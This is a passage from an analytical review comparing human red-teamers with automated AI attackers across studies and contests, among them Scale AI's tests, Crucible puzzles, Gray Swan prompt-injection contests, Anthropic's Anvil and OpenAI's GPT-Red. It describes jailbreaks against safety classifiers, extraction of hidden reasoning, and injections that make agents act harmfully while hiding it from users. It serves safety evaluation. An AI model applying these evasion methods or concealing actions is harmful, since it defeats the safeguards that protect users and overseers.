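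Hong and colleagues' best-known result has a similar problem. They attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that had been through extensive safety training, and reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies. Most of the replies they print are polite corrections. In one, the model explains that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient, which the judge rates 99% likely to be toxic. The model had been instructed to explain why if a question made no sense. The generator seems to have learned to ask muddled questions, and the judge misclassified the explanations as insults. Some of the explanations are silly or false, but they aren't the toxic replies safety training is meant to prevent.

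Hong and colleagues did test for this kind of error, though with a different judge and target. They asked GPT-4 to classify replies from Dolly, an open model with weaker safeguards. The judge flagged 44.5% of the replies as toxic, and GPT-4 agreed on 23.6% of all replies. Hong and colleagues report the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are really toxic) as 71%, but these figures imply 53%.

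They also ran a small trial in which 16 people, drawn from the researchers and their colleagues, each spent five minutes attacking Llama 2. None of their 100 attempts got a reply that the judge scored above 0.5. The trial can't support MIT CSAIL's claim that the curiosity method "outperformed human testers". If the generator used 40,000 prompts, as in the experiments with the same set-up, its 196 successes amount to about one in 200. People with the same success rate would have about a 60% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The participants were also trying to get replies that were actually toxic, while the generator could learn from the judge's scores that a muddled question about a cat was enough to get a high score.

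For the same reason, the reinforcement learning results in Perez and colleagues' experiment need more checking than the zero-shot results. The generator that reached 42.3% was trained on the judge's scores and could have learned the judge's mistakes, whereas the zero-shot generator was not trained on them.

These experiments date from an early period when researchers treated a rude chatbot reply as a serious finding and often improvised their judges. Researchers now more often test attackers on shared sets of harmful tasks, with judges checked against human labels. *HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods, including zero-shot and few-shot generation, against 33 models and found that every method did poorly against at least one model.

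## Contests and published comparisons between people and automated attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced testers with six automated attacks on HarmBench's requests, and the testers succeeded far more often. Later comparisons were closer, and one favoured automation. None of these comparisons gave people and machines the same time, number of tries and feedback, so the gaps in success rates reflect those differences as well as skill.

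### Experienced testers against six automated attacks

Li and colleagues' study comes from Scale AI, which sells red teaming and so has an interest in human testers doing well. Most of the testers had attacked at least three leading language models before release, so they were closer to a team of experts than to the crowdworkers Anthropic recruited in 2022. Each tester worked alone in an ordinary chat window for up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. OpenAI's GPT-4o made a final check of the jailbreaks that reviewers approved.

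The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, each with a different defence. RR and Cygnet change the model's internal activations, and LAT applies adversarial training to those activations. DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. The table gives the share of 240 requests on which each kind of attacker succeeded.

| Defence | People | Any of the six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
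|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result.

Much of the humans' wide lead could come from being able to hold a conversation. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, already existed, but its creators had not released the code. Only three of the six automated attacks used a language model to write prompts, and one of those was the zero-shot method that Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

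The study is better evidence against using automated attacks to rank defences. Cygnet looked safer than RR under those attacks, but human testers broke Cygnet on far more of the requests.

In a separate trial, the testers attacked a model that had gone through "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They recovered the answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks together. The zero-shot method recovered one answer. The testers had no biosecurity training and found half an hour too short, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit and stopped the trial after 240 hours of work.

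Human testing was slow even with the half-hour limit. Successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average. If each failure took the full half-hour, testing that one defence took about 87 hours, not counting any second attempts.

### Model attackers with human coaching

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, another team at Scale AI (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, February 2025) reported a much smaller gap. An experienced tester persuaded commercial models to act as attackers, which got around their usual refusal to write jailbreaks. The team then gave these models nine strategies drawn from its own experience. The attacking model had up to ten attempts with each strategy. In each attempt it planned its approach, talked with the target for a few turns and received a judge's verdict, so a single request could involve as many as 90 conversations.

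Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of 200 HarmBench requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 91.0%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures, but its results table and introduction both give them as stated here.) Human testers using the 2024 study's procedure succeeded on 98.0%. The researchers also compared results on RR, which they treated as an example of a strong safeguard.

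| Target | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro as attacker | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 93.0% | 88.7% |
| RR | 51.7% | 32.5% | 83.3% |

Together, the two model attackers succeeded on 197 of the 200 requests against GPT-4o, one more than the human testers. Up to three people could work on each request, so comparing them with a pair of models may be fairer than comparing them with a single model.

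These results give only limited support to the idea that a model attacks well because it has read the web. People supplied the strategies, and the attackers found more jailbreaks as the researchers added strategies to the set. When the researchers gave an attacker the whole list and let it choose, it did worse. Some models were willing to attack but did it poorly. GPT-4o wrote poor attacks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, succeeded on at most 20% of 50 sampled requests, while the two best attackers succeeded on almost all of them.

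The best algorithm against GPT-4o was Best-of-N, which resubmits a request with random changes until something works. It uses no persuasion or knowledge of human tactics, but its success rate came within five percentage points of that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a well-coached model. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the harder of the two targets, Best-of-N had a reported success rate of 78.0%, compared with 24.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it needed a very large number of attempts.

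### Programs against typing

Two months later, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reported results that favoured automation. The data came from Crucible, a free website where users try to break language models set up as puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model guards a secret string and the user wins by extracting it. The site verifies each solution, so judging errors are much less of a problem than in studies of harmful text.

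Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users who automated at least part of the work solved 69.5% of their cases, and users who did everything by hand solved 47.6%.

"Automated" here refers to programs that the users ran. Mulla and colleagues identified them from the timing, volume and content of the messages, regardless of whether a language model had written the attacks. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked by hand. The study therefore compares people who typed with people who programmed, and provides little evidence about language models as attackers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a 2026 paper, cites the 69.5% figure in support of using AI agents, which goes further than the evidence supports.

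Automated users had a higher success rate than manual users on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so they didn't succeed more often just by choosing easier ones. If manual users had attempted the same mix of puzzles as automated users, with their own success rate on each one, they would have solved about 48% overall, almost exactly their actual rate.

Persistence is a more likely explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. Some of this difference comes from how the sessions were classified, because Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after five messages counted as a manual failure. Users who can write a program to attack a model also probably know more about models than the average visitor, and would do better by hand too.

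When manual users solved a puzzle, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated users. A user who can solve a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the automated cases include more of the slow ones, and the difference in medians doesn't show that people are faster at the same task.

Results for single puzzles are often based on very few people. On the puzzle *turtle*, automated users succeeded 75% of the time and manual users 8%, but only about four users automated their work. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of language models as attackers, includes the same puzzle. Three models solved it, while 6% of human operators had done so. The attackers in this comparison were language models, but the 6% describes the average person who tried, the lowest of the four standards for human performance. The puzzle had also been public since October 2024, so the models'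 training text may have included discussion of it.

### The same 29 scenarios

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between people and a model-driven attacker. They attacked 12 published defences with several methods, including an online contest with more than 500 participants. The overall winner received $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200.

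Contestants wrote prompt injections that had to make an AI agent carry out a task the attacker wanted. They saw the models only under false names and didn't know whether a defence was in place.

The automated attacker was a search program built around Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model read earlier attempts and the target's responses, then proposed new versions. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept the most promising attempts to revise further. It could send up to 800 queries in each scenario.

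People and the search program both attacked 29 scenarios, which combined several models and defences. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search.

The contest also shows that success rates per submission can be misleading. In one challenge, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with no defence, and 43.7% succeeded with a defence called Spotlighting. The defence probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Contestants chose where to spend their effort and could reuse what they had learned, so the two rates may come from different people with different amounts of practice.

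### Contests in 2026

The most detailed recent record of human attackers comes from a contest run by Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually judged the message.

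Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They submitted only 67,634 of these for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%. Nasr and colleagues reported the success rate per submission for their own contest, so anyone comparing the two contests would have to convert one of the rates first. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded, but contestants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results (35.1%).

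Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public bug bounty. Other organisers have held contests between machines. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one from April 2026 with 22 automated attackers and 21 defenders. In a related experiment, Claude Opus attacked Gemini and succeeded in 10 of 15 battles under one version of a prompt and in none under another. A single trial is therefore very weak evidence of how good a model is at attacking.

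By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's contest had largely stopped working on the strongest models. They succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team built an automated attacker from 16 agents that worked in pairs and shared notes, with a budget of 320 attempts per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the agents succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 attempts. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that surround the model in normal use.

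People and machines faced different tests, so the apparent reversal of the earlier results may not be real. The agents only had to make the target take an action unrelated to the user's request, and that action was usually harmless. Gray Swan's contestants had to cause a harmful action and usually had to conceal it.

The figure of less than 1% also comes from replaying attacks that people had written for other models, whereas the agents could adapt their attacks to the target. Replayed attacks can greatly understate the danger from a live attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, a standard fixed attack never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Skilled people attacking Gemini 4 Argon directly might do far better than the replayed attacks did.

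### When two success rates can be compared

In an appendix to their paper, Nasr and colleagues discuss two obstacles to comparing people with machines. The first is that skill varies enormously in an open contest. Beginners may write most of the attacks, and some participants submit spam, perhaps using a script. The average contestant is therefore a poor comparison for a carefully built program.

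The second obstacle is the cost of an attempt. The best contestant needed as few as 50 queries, while the search used up to 800. But a person would need five hours for 50 queries at the pace of Anthropic's 2022 campaign, which was ten conversations an hour. A program could send 800 in the same time if each took 22 seconds. The program might finish sooner, and whether it is cheaper would depend on wages and computing prices.

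A score that treats all contestants as one attacker also doesn't measure how good a typical contestant is, because the formula for repeated tries applies to people too. If 300 people each have an independent 2% chance of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.8%. The chance is nearly the same, 100%, if one expert always succeeds and the other 299 people never do.

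The search ran only once in each scenario. If each run in each scenario had an independent 69% chance of success, five runs would have a 92% chance of breaking all 29, but extra runs would add nothing if the search could never break nine of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help a good deal, because the results varied widely from run to run.

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a more general test of when two success rates can be compared. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, in the way that the survival rate in a medical trial estimates patients' chances more widely. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and conditions such as access to the target and the number of tries. A comparison then has to satisfy two conditions:

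- *Conceptual coherence*: it must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition.
- *Measurement validity*: each measured rate must be an accurate estimate of its own probability.

One published comparison, which reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, fails the first condition. For the higher rate, a request counted as broken if the most promising of 392 replies was harmful, while the lower rate came from a single reply to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any method that gets many tries with simply repeating the request. When they gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods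 in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

The second condition can fail even when both attackers face the same judge. Suppose two attackers each succeed on half of their attempts. For the first, the judge correctly counts 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, the judge correctly counts 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the second attacker seems much better. Uneven errors like these are quite possible, because people and programs write different kinds of attack and get different kinds of reply.

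*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* reports that a model attacker broke 93.0% of requests on GPT-4o and human testers broke 98.0%. Comparing the figures makes some sense, because both count requests broken at least once. But the model could hold up to 90 conversations per request, while people had one to three half-hour sessions. Human reviewers and GPT-4o had to accept the testers' jailbreaks, whereas two automated judges had to accept the model's. The gap is ten requests out of 200, and these differences could easily have produced it or hidden a larger one. The evidence supports the conclusion that a coached model with many tries can break nearly everything on GPT-4o that experts can, but it can't establish that experts are five points better.

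The comparison on RR has another flaw. Kritz and colleagues took the human figure from the 2024 study, which used a different list of requests. People succeeded on 124 of that study's 240 requests, of which 159 were plain and 81 came with background material. The model attacker faced only plain requests and succeeded on 32.5% of them. To reach 124 while doing no better than the model on plain requests, people would have had to succeed on about 72 of the other 81, or 89%, which is possible but unlikely. The people probably did beat this model attacker on RR, but by an uncertain margin.

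Measurement is less of a problem in *The Attacker Moves Second*, since a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. The human attackers could appeal against a verdict, which gave them a small advantage. The search program had an advantage against detectors because it received their confidence scores.

However, 100% is the chance that anyone in a crowd succeeds, while 69% is the chance that a single run of the search does, so comparing them can't establish that a person is a better attacker than the search. The search still missed nine scenarios that somebody could break. A developer who had relied on it alone would have overlooked those weaknesses, and one working attack is enough to prove that each exists.

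In the contest's other headline result, the best individual scored 75% and the search scored 69%. That is a lead of about two scenarios, and it compares the best of three people with a single run of the search. This is too little data to settle whether a top human attacker is better than the search.

### The best of many attackers

Contests are most useful for finding out whether anyone can break a system. NIST, the US standards agency, calls them a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure. Contest results depend heavily on a few people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers a month-long contest in 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. Gray Swan reported that the top five contestants each finished with 924 distinct breaks and were ranked by speed. The tie suggests that they had run out of things to break.

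Dziemian and colleagues describe a prompt injection contest that shows the same pattern. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models and in at least three scenarios. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models. Four individuals wrote all the attacks in four of the groups. A developer who hired ten testers would probably miss all four.

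Contests are a poor guide to what a typical hired tester would do. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a puzzle, and half of them made 18 attempts or fewer. A hired tester has to keep going, usually has some training and gets paid without having to win a prize. The testers in Scale AI's 2024 study are a better guide. Their success rates were between about 52% and 88%, but they attacked versions of a small model that is now far out of date.

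The human entries in a contest may not be entirely human work either. Crucible gave users sample code for sending attacks automatically, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of their contestants used scripts. If participants can also ask a language model for ideas, a high score may partly reflect the model's help.

Researchers also cannot tell from a contest why an automated attacker succeeds. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* combined a capable model, whatever that model had learned from the web, and hundreds of queries with feedback. Among the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries was 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 110 against GPT-5 Mini protected by a defence called MELON. An attacker that learns from its failures and one that simply keeps trying would both produce figures like these. To tell them apart, researchers could let the same model make the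 same number of attempts without seeing the target's responses.

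## Developers' tests of automated attackers on their own safeguards

A developer can examine an automated attacker more closely than a contest organiser can, because the developer owns the target, has records of earlier human attacks, and can rerun the test after changing the attacker's tools or underlying model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that an attacker they had built did better than people. Anthropic's results are more useful for judging the argument about internet text, because the company also compared the attacker's strategies with those people used.

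### Human attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. In 2025 it offered a bounty to people who could get past them in a public challenge with eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and the other two used several jailbreaks.

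UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these classifiers and counts only one attack as fully successful. That is a strict standard, since three other teams also got through every level. UK AISI later beat the classifiers with a fully automated method, which it believes was the first to do so.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor Anthropic then built. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system also added less than a fortieth as much computation as one of the team's simpler designs.

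The absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the new system is harder to break. People had fully beaten the older system once in about 3,700 hours, so if the new one had been just as easy to break, equally skilled testers would still have had about a 63% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. The rate at which testers found vulnerabilities is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one rare event, and the new system had the lowest rate of all those the researchers tested.

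Strong safeguards are hard to test by hand. When people break them only once every few thousand hours, a developer can't tell from those few successes whether the latest version is better than the last, especially before a release date.

### Anvil and the biology bounties

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed "the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants" at jailbreaking its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027 and completed the work on 6 October 2026. It made the system public in November under the name Anvil. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system in which Claude searches for jailbreaks on its own and helps design better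 safeguards.

*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives a detailed summary of Anthropic's technical article on Anvil. Anvil starts many separate Claude tasks, which attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Each task reads the target's reply and revises its next message. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from.

Anthropic compared the automated attacker Anvil with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It tested eight questions from the bounties on three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairings. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anthropic reports that this took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

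The result is unlikely to be luck. The pairings aren't independent, because each question appears three times, but even if only the eight questions counted, an attacker evenly matched with people would win at least seven only 3.5% of the time. The attacker was also compared with the best submission, a much higher standard than the average tester.

But the human effort was sometimes modest. 智东西 reports that testers in one of the bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, roughly the work of one and a half full-time testers. They found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. For the remaining four, there was apparently no successful human attack to compare with Anvil's results. Comparing 48 hours with seven weeks also doesn't measure how much work each side did, because elapsed time favours a system that works on many attempts at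 once.

In a fairer comparison, at the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average. For universal jailbreaks, Anthropic compared the two best candidates that people had submitted in the latest bounty with three from Anvil, and Anvil's did better both on average and in the worst case.

"More severe" in these results means more severe on Anthropic's own scale, and a specialist outside the company might rank some of the answers differently. In a separate proposal about cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

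Access may also matter. Anvil has a tool for checking the scores that a classifier gives a message. If the bounty participants could see only whether a message got through, Anvil had much more informative feedback. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government testers from the two countries prototypes of its safeguards and unprotected versions of its models. Anthropic concluded that deeper access led the testers to more sophisticated discoveries.

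### The strategies each side found

Anthropic's researchers had Claude describe the methods in samples of the human and Anvil attacks from the biology tests. Claude then grouped the methods into 54 strategies.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | How well they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| Only people | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
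| Only Anvil | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

The most direct evidence so far on breadth favours people, who together used 48 of the 54 strategies (89%), while Anvil used 36 (67%). They had 30 strategies in common, and only six were unique to Anvil. Anvil therefore seems to have won mainly by carrying out familiar strategies better, rather than by learning more strategies from its training text.

The result is consistent with a model having a wider range of strategies than any one tester. The 48 strategies came from a crowd, and probably few people, if any, used as many as 36 on their own. But a developer that runs a bounty already has access to a crowd, and in this case the crowd used more strategies than the model.

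Anvil's lead on the shared strategies is probably not due to chance, since an evenly matched attacker would come out ahead on at least 21 of 30 only about 2% of the time. However, the scores are averages, and beginners in an open bounty lower the human average without making the best human attack any worse. Similarly, the 18 strategies that only people used have a low median score, but the best of them may have scored much higher, and a developer would want to know about even one that worked.

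The counts come from random samples, which can easily miss a strategy that one side seldom used. Some of the 18 "human" strategies may appear in Anvil's full records, and some of Anvil's six may appear in the human ones. The total of 54 also depends on how finely Claude divided the methods. A coarser grouping would merge some strategies and probably increase the overlap, and another model or a person might have grouped them differently.

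Some of the ideas Anvil shared with people may have come from Anthropic's researchers, through the starting strategies, rather than from Claude's training text. In that case, even 36 overstates the range the model would have produced unaided.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. If the first catch has a animals, the second has b, and m appear in both, the estimated population is

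ab/m.

With 48 strategies from people, 36 from Anvil and 30 from both, this gives a total of about 58, four more than the two searches found together. The method assumes that the searches were independent and that every strategy was equally easy to find, and neither is likely here. Both sides will have found the obvious strategies, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The number of undiscovered strategies could be much larger than four.

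### Hacking tasks and a stricter rule

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests required the target to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers, whereas the biology tests only required it to give dangerous information. Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks across four benchmarks. The hardest was ExploitBench V8, which has 41 tasks based on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages for each of these tasks.

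The safeguards still increased the number of messages an attack took. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, because the hacking itself is difficult, and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. A success rate alone would not show this protection, which could matter a great deal if the developer notices and bans an account before it has sent several thousand messages.

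Anthropic also hired outside experts for a direct comparison. It combined six tasks with four model endpoints to make 24 pairings. The experts attempted 22 and reported breaking 11. When Anthropic checked their records, it found that in nine of the 11 they had used another model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic required the protected target to perform every step itself, so the experts had only two valid successes. Anvil had 24, and each first success took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

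The rule makes sense as a test of the safeguards, because a result in which an unprotected model does the dangerous part of the work shows little about whether the protected one would have done it. Anvil needs the same restriction, since the Claude model that runs the attack may be able to write the code itself. But the rule is less suitable for measuring how dangerous the experts are. A criminal would willingly use a second model, and experts who didn't know about the rule had no reason to avoid one. Anvil is well ahead with or without the rule, but the experts' success rate is 9% with it and 50% without it.

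智东西 reports another cybersecurity exercise in which two outside teams spent over 225 hours testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. They sent more than 42,000 requests, or about three a minute, so they probably automated at least part of the work.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

In Anthropic's third set of tests, attackers tried to make a model reveal the reasoning it writes before answering, which Anthropic hides from users. The model worked on problems in mathematics, science and programming during these attacks. Anthropic scored each leak by how complete it was and counted only those above a set threshold.

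Anvil, a model-driven attacker, found its first substantial leak after 435 requests. Human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. They sent those requests in a little over 27 hours, or about one a second. That is too fast to type by hand, so the test compared Anvil with people running programs.

The figure of 235 is also very uncertain, because it rests on one first success for each side. If every request by a given attacker had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000, so Anvil's lead is unlikely to be luck. The number of problems on which Anvil succeeded is stronger evidence. It had caused leaks on at least 38 of 76 problems by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first success.

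The worst leaks that Anvil and the human experts found were about equally severe. Anthropic concludes that Anvil's advantage here was efficiency and coverage. In the biology test, by contrast, Anvil also found worse failures than people did. The result here shows that an automated attacker can be much faster than experts without finding anything more serious.

Anthropic then used Anvil to improve the classifiers that prevent these leaks. To speed up repeated testing, the researchers built a set of 79 sessions, each pairing a problem with a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order.

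| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

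The improvement looks far larger when measured with fixed attacks than with Anvil. The share of fixed attacks that got through fell by a factor of almost 80, but Anvil, which can adapt, needed only about three times as many requests as before. Results from real traffic suggest that the improvement reached users, though Anthropic made other changes in the same period and doesn't attribute all of the improvement to Anvil.

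### Where Anvil's strength comes from

Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best automated attacker completed 75 with a similar budget. The previous attacker could go back to an earlier point in a conversation, but it couldn't check classifier scores and had no tools for exploring complex strategies. If both used the same Claude model, their knowledge from pretraining was identical, so the improvement came from better search and feedback.

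Anvil's behaviour also suggests that it searches extensively. In more than 84% of its cybersecurity sessions, it made at least five consecutive attempts to find out what the classifier would allow before moving to the next part of the task. This doesn't require many tricks, but few people have the patience to do it thousands of times.

智东西 reports that Anvil usually broke through more often when it ran on stronger versions of Claude. This is evidence against Zico Kolter's view that models don't become good attackers just by improving generally, because Anvil relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning and ability to work as an agent. But like other comparisons of weaker and stronger models, the result doesn't show whether the stronger models did better because they were more able or because they knew more.

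On another point, the tests support Kolter's view that refusals make commercial models poor attackers. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of those at the first request. Someone with an ordinary Claude account therefore couldn't easily build a copy of Anvil, though someone with an equally capable model that lacked such safeguards might be able to.

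### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained a strong attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. It started with a language model that had no special training as an attacker and had it compete against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could have learned to do nothing.

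Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success. Because the defending models were also being trained, attacks that worked early on would later fail, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new ones to succeed. Gopher's training in 2022 lacked this pressure, and its attacks narrowed to a single kind of question. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

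To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI recreated the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had described. GPT-Red and the humans separately attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans in 13%.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people, attempts or hours were behind this very large gap. Extra attempts alone could account for a lot of it. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker no more skilled than the human group could go from 13% to 84% by making about 13 times as many attempts. On Crucible, the puzzle site, the difference in attempts between automated and manual sessions was larger than that. In practice, some scenarios are harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than this. GPT-Red may well be the more skilled attacker,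 but we can't tell from the percentages by how much.

The human success rate of 13% is also surprisingly low. In the contest that OpenAI copied, people broke even the most resistant model in about a third of the scenarios. GPT-5.1 may have been harder to attack than that model, or OpenAI may have had fewer or less persistent attackers, or counted success differently. The 13% shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what a large and motivated crowd can do.

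GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside a test environment. Its target was an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's actions. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is evidence that GPT-Red can attack a real system, but not that it does so better than people, because no person tried the same thing. A human attacker would also rarely have such a good simulation.

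The most useful test for the argument about internet text had no human attackers either. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 prompted to act as an attacker. Each tried to steal data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-5.5 had presumably been trained on a similar share of the web, so training on internet text alone doesn't explain GPT-Red's lead. The most likely explanation is GPT-Red's long practice against other models, although the test covered only ten scenarios.

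An early version of GPT-Red also discovered what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. If nobody had written about them before, GPT-Red must have found them through practice rather than remembered them from its training text. But OpenAI can't easily rule out that someone had already described them in a forum, and the model may have combined ideas that it had read about separately.

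### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.3. The completed GPT-Red then generated attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and the attacks that imitate reasoning now succeed less than 10% of the time.

The 0.05% figure needs careful reading because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that later tested it. OpenAI used test environments that were not part of the training, but the model could still have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never tried to exploit. The improvement was smaller on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, where GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures as the best production model from four months earlier.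 OpenAI also reports that further self-play has uncovered new threats that break existing models.

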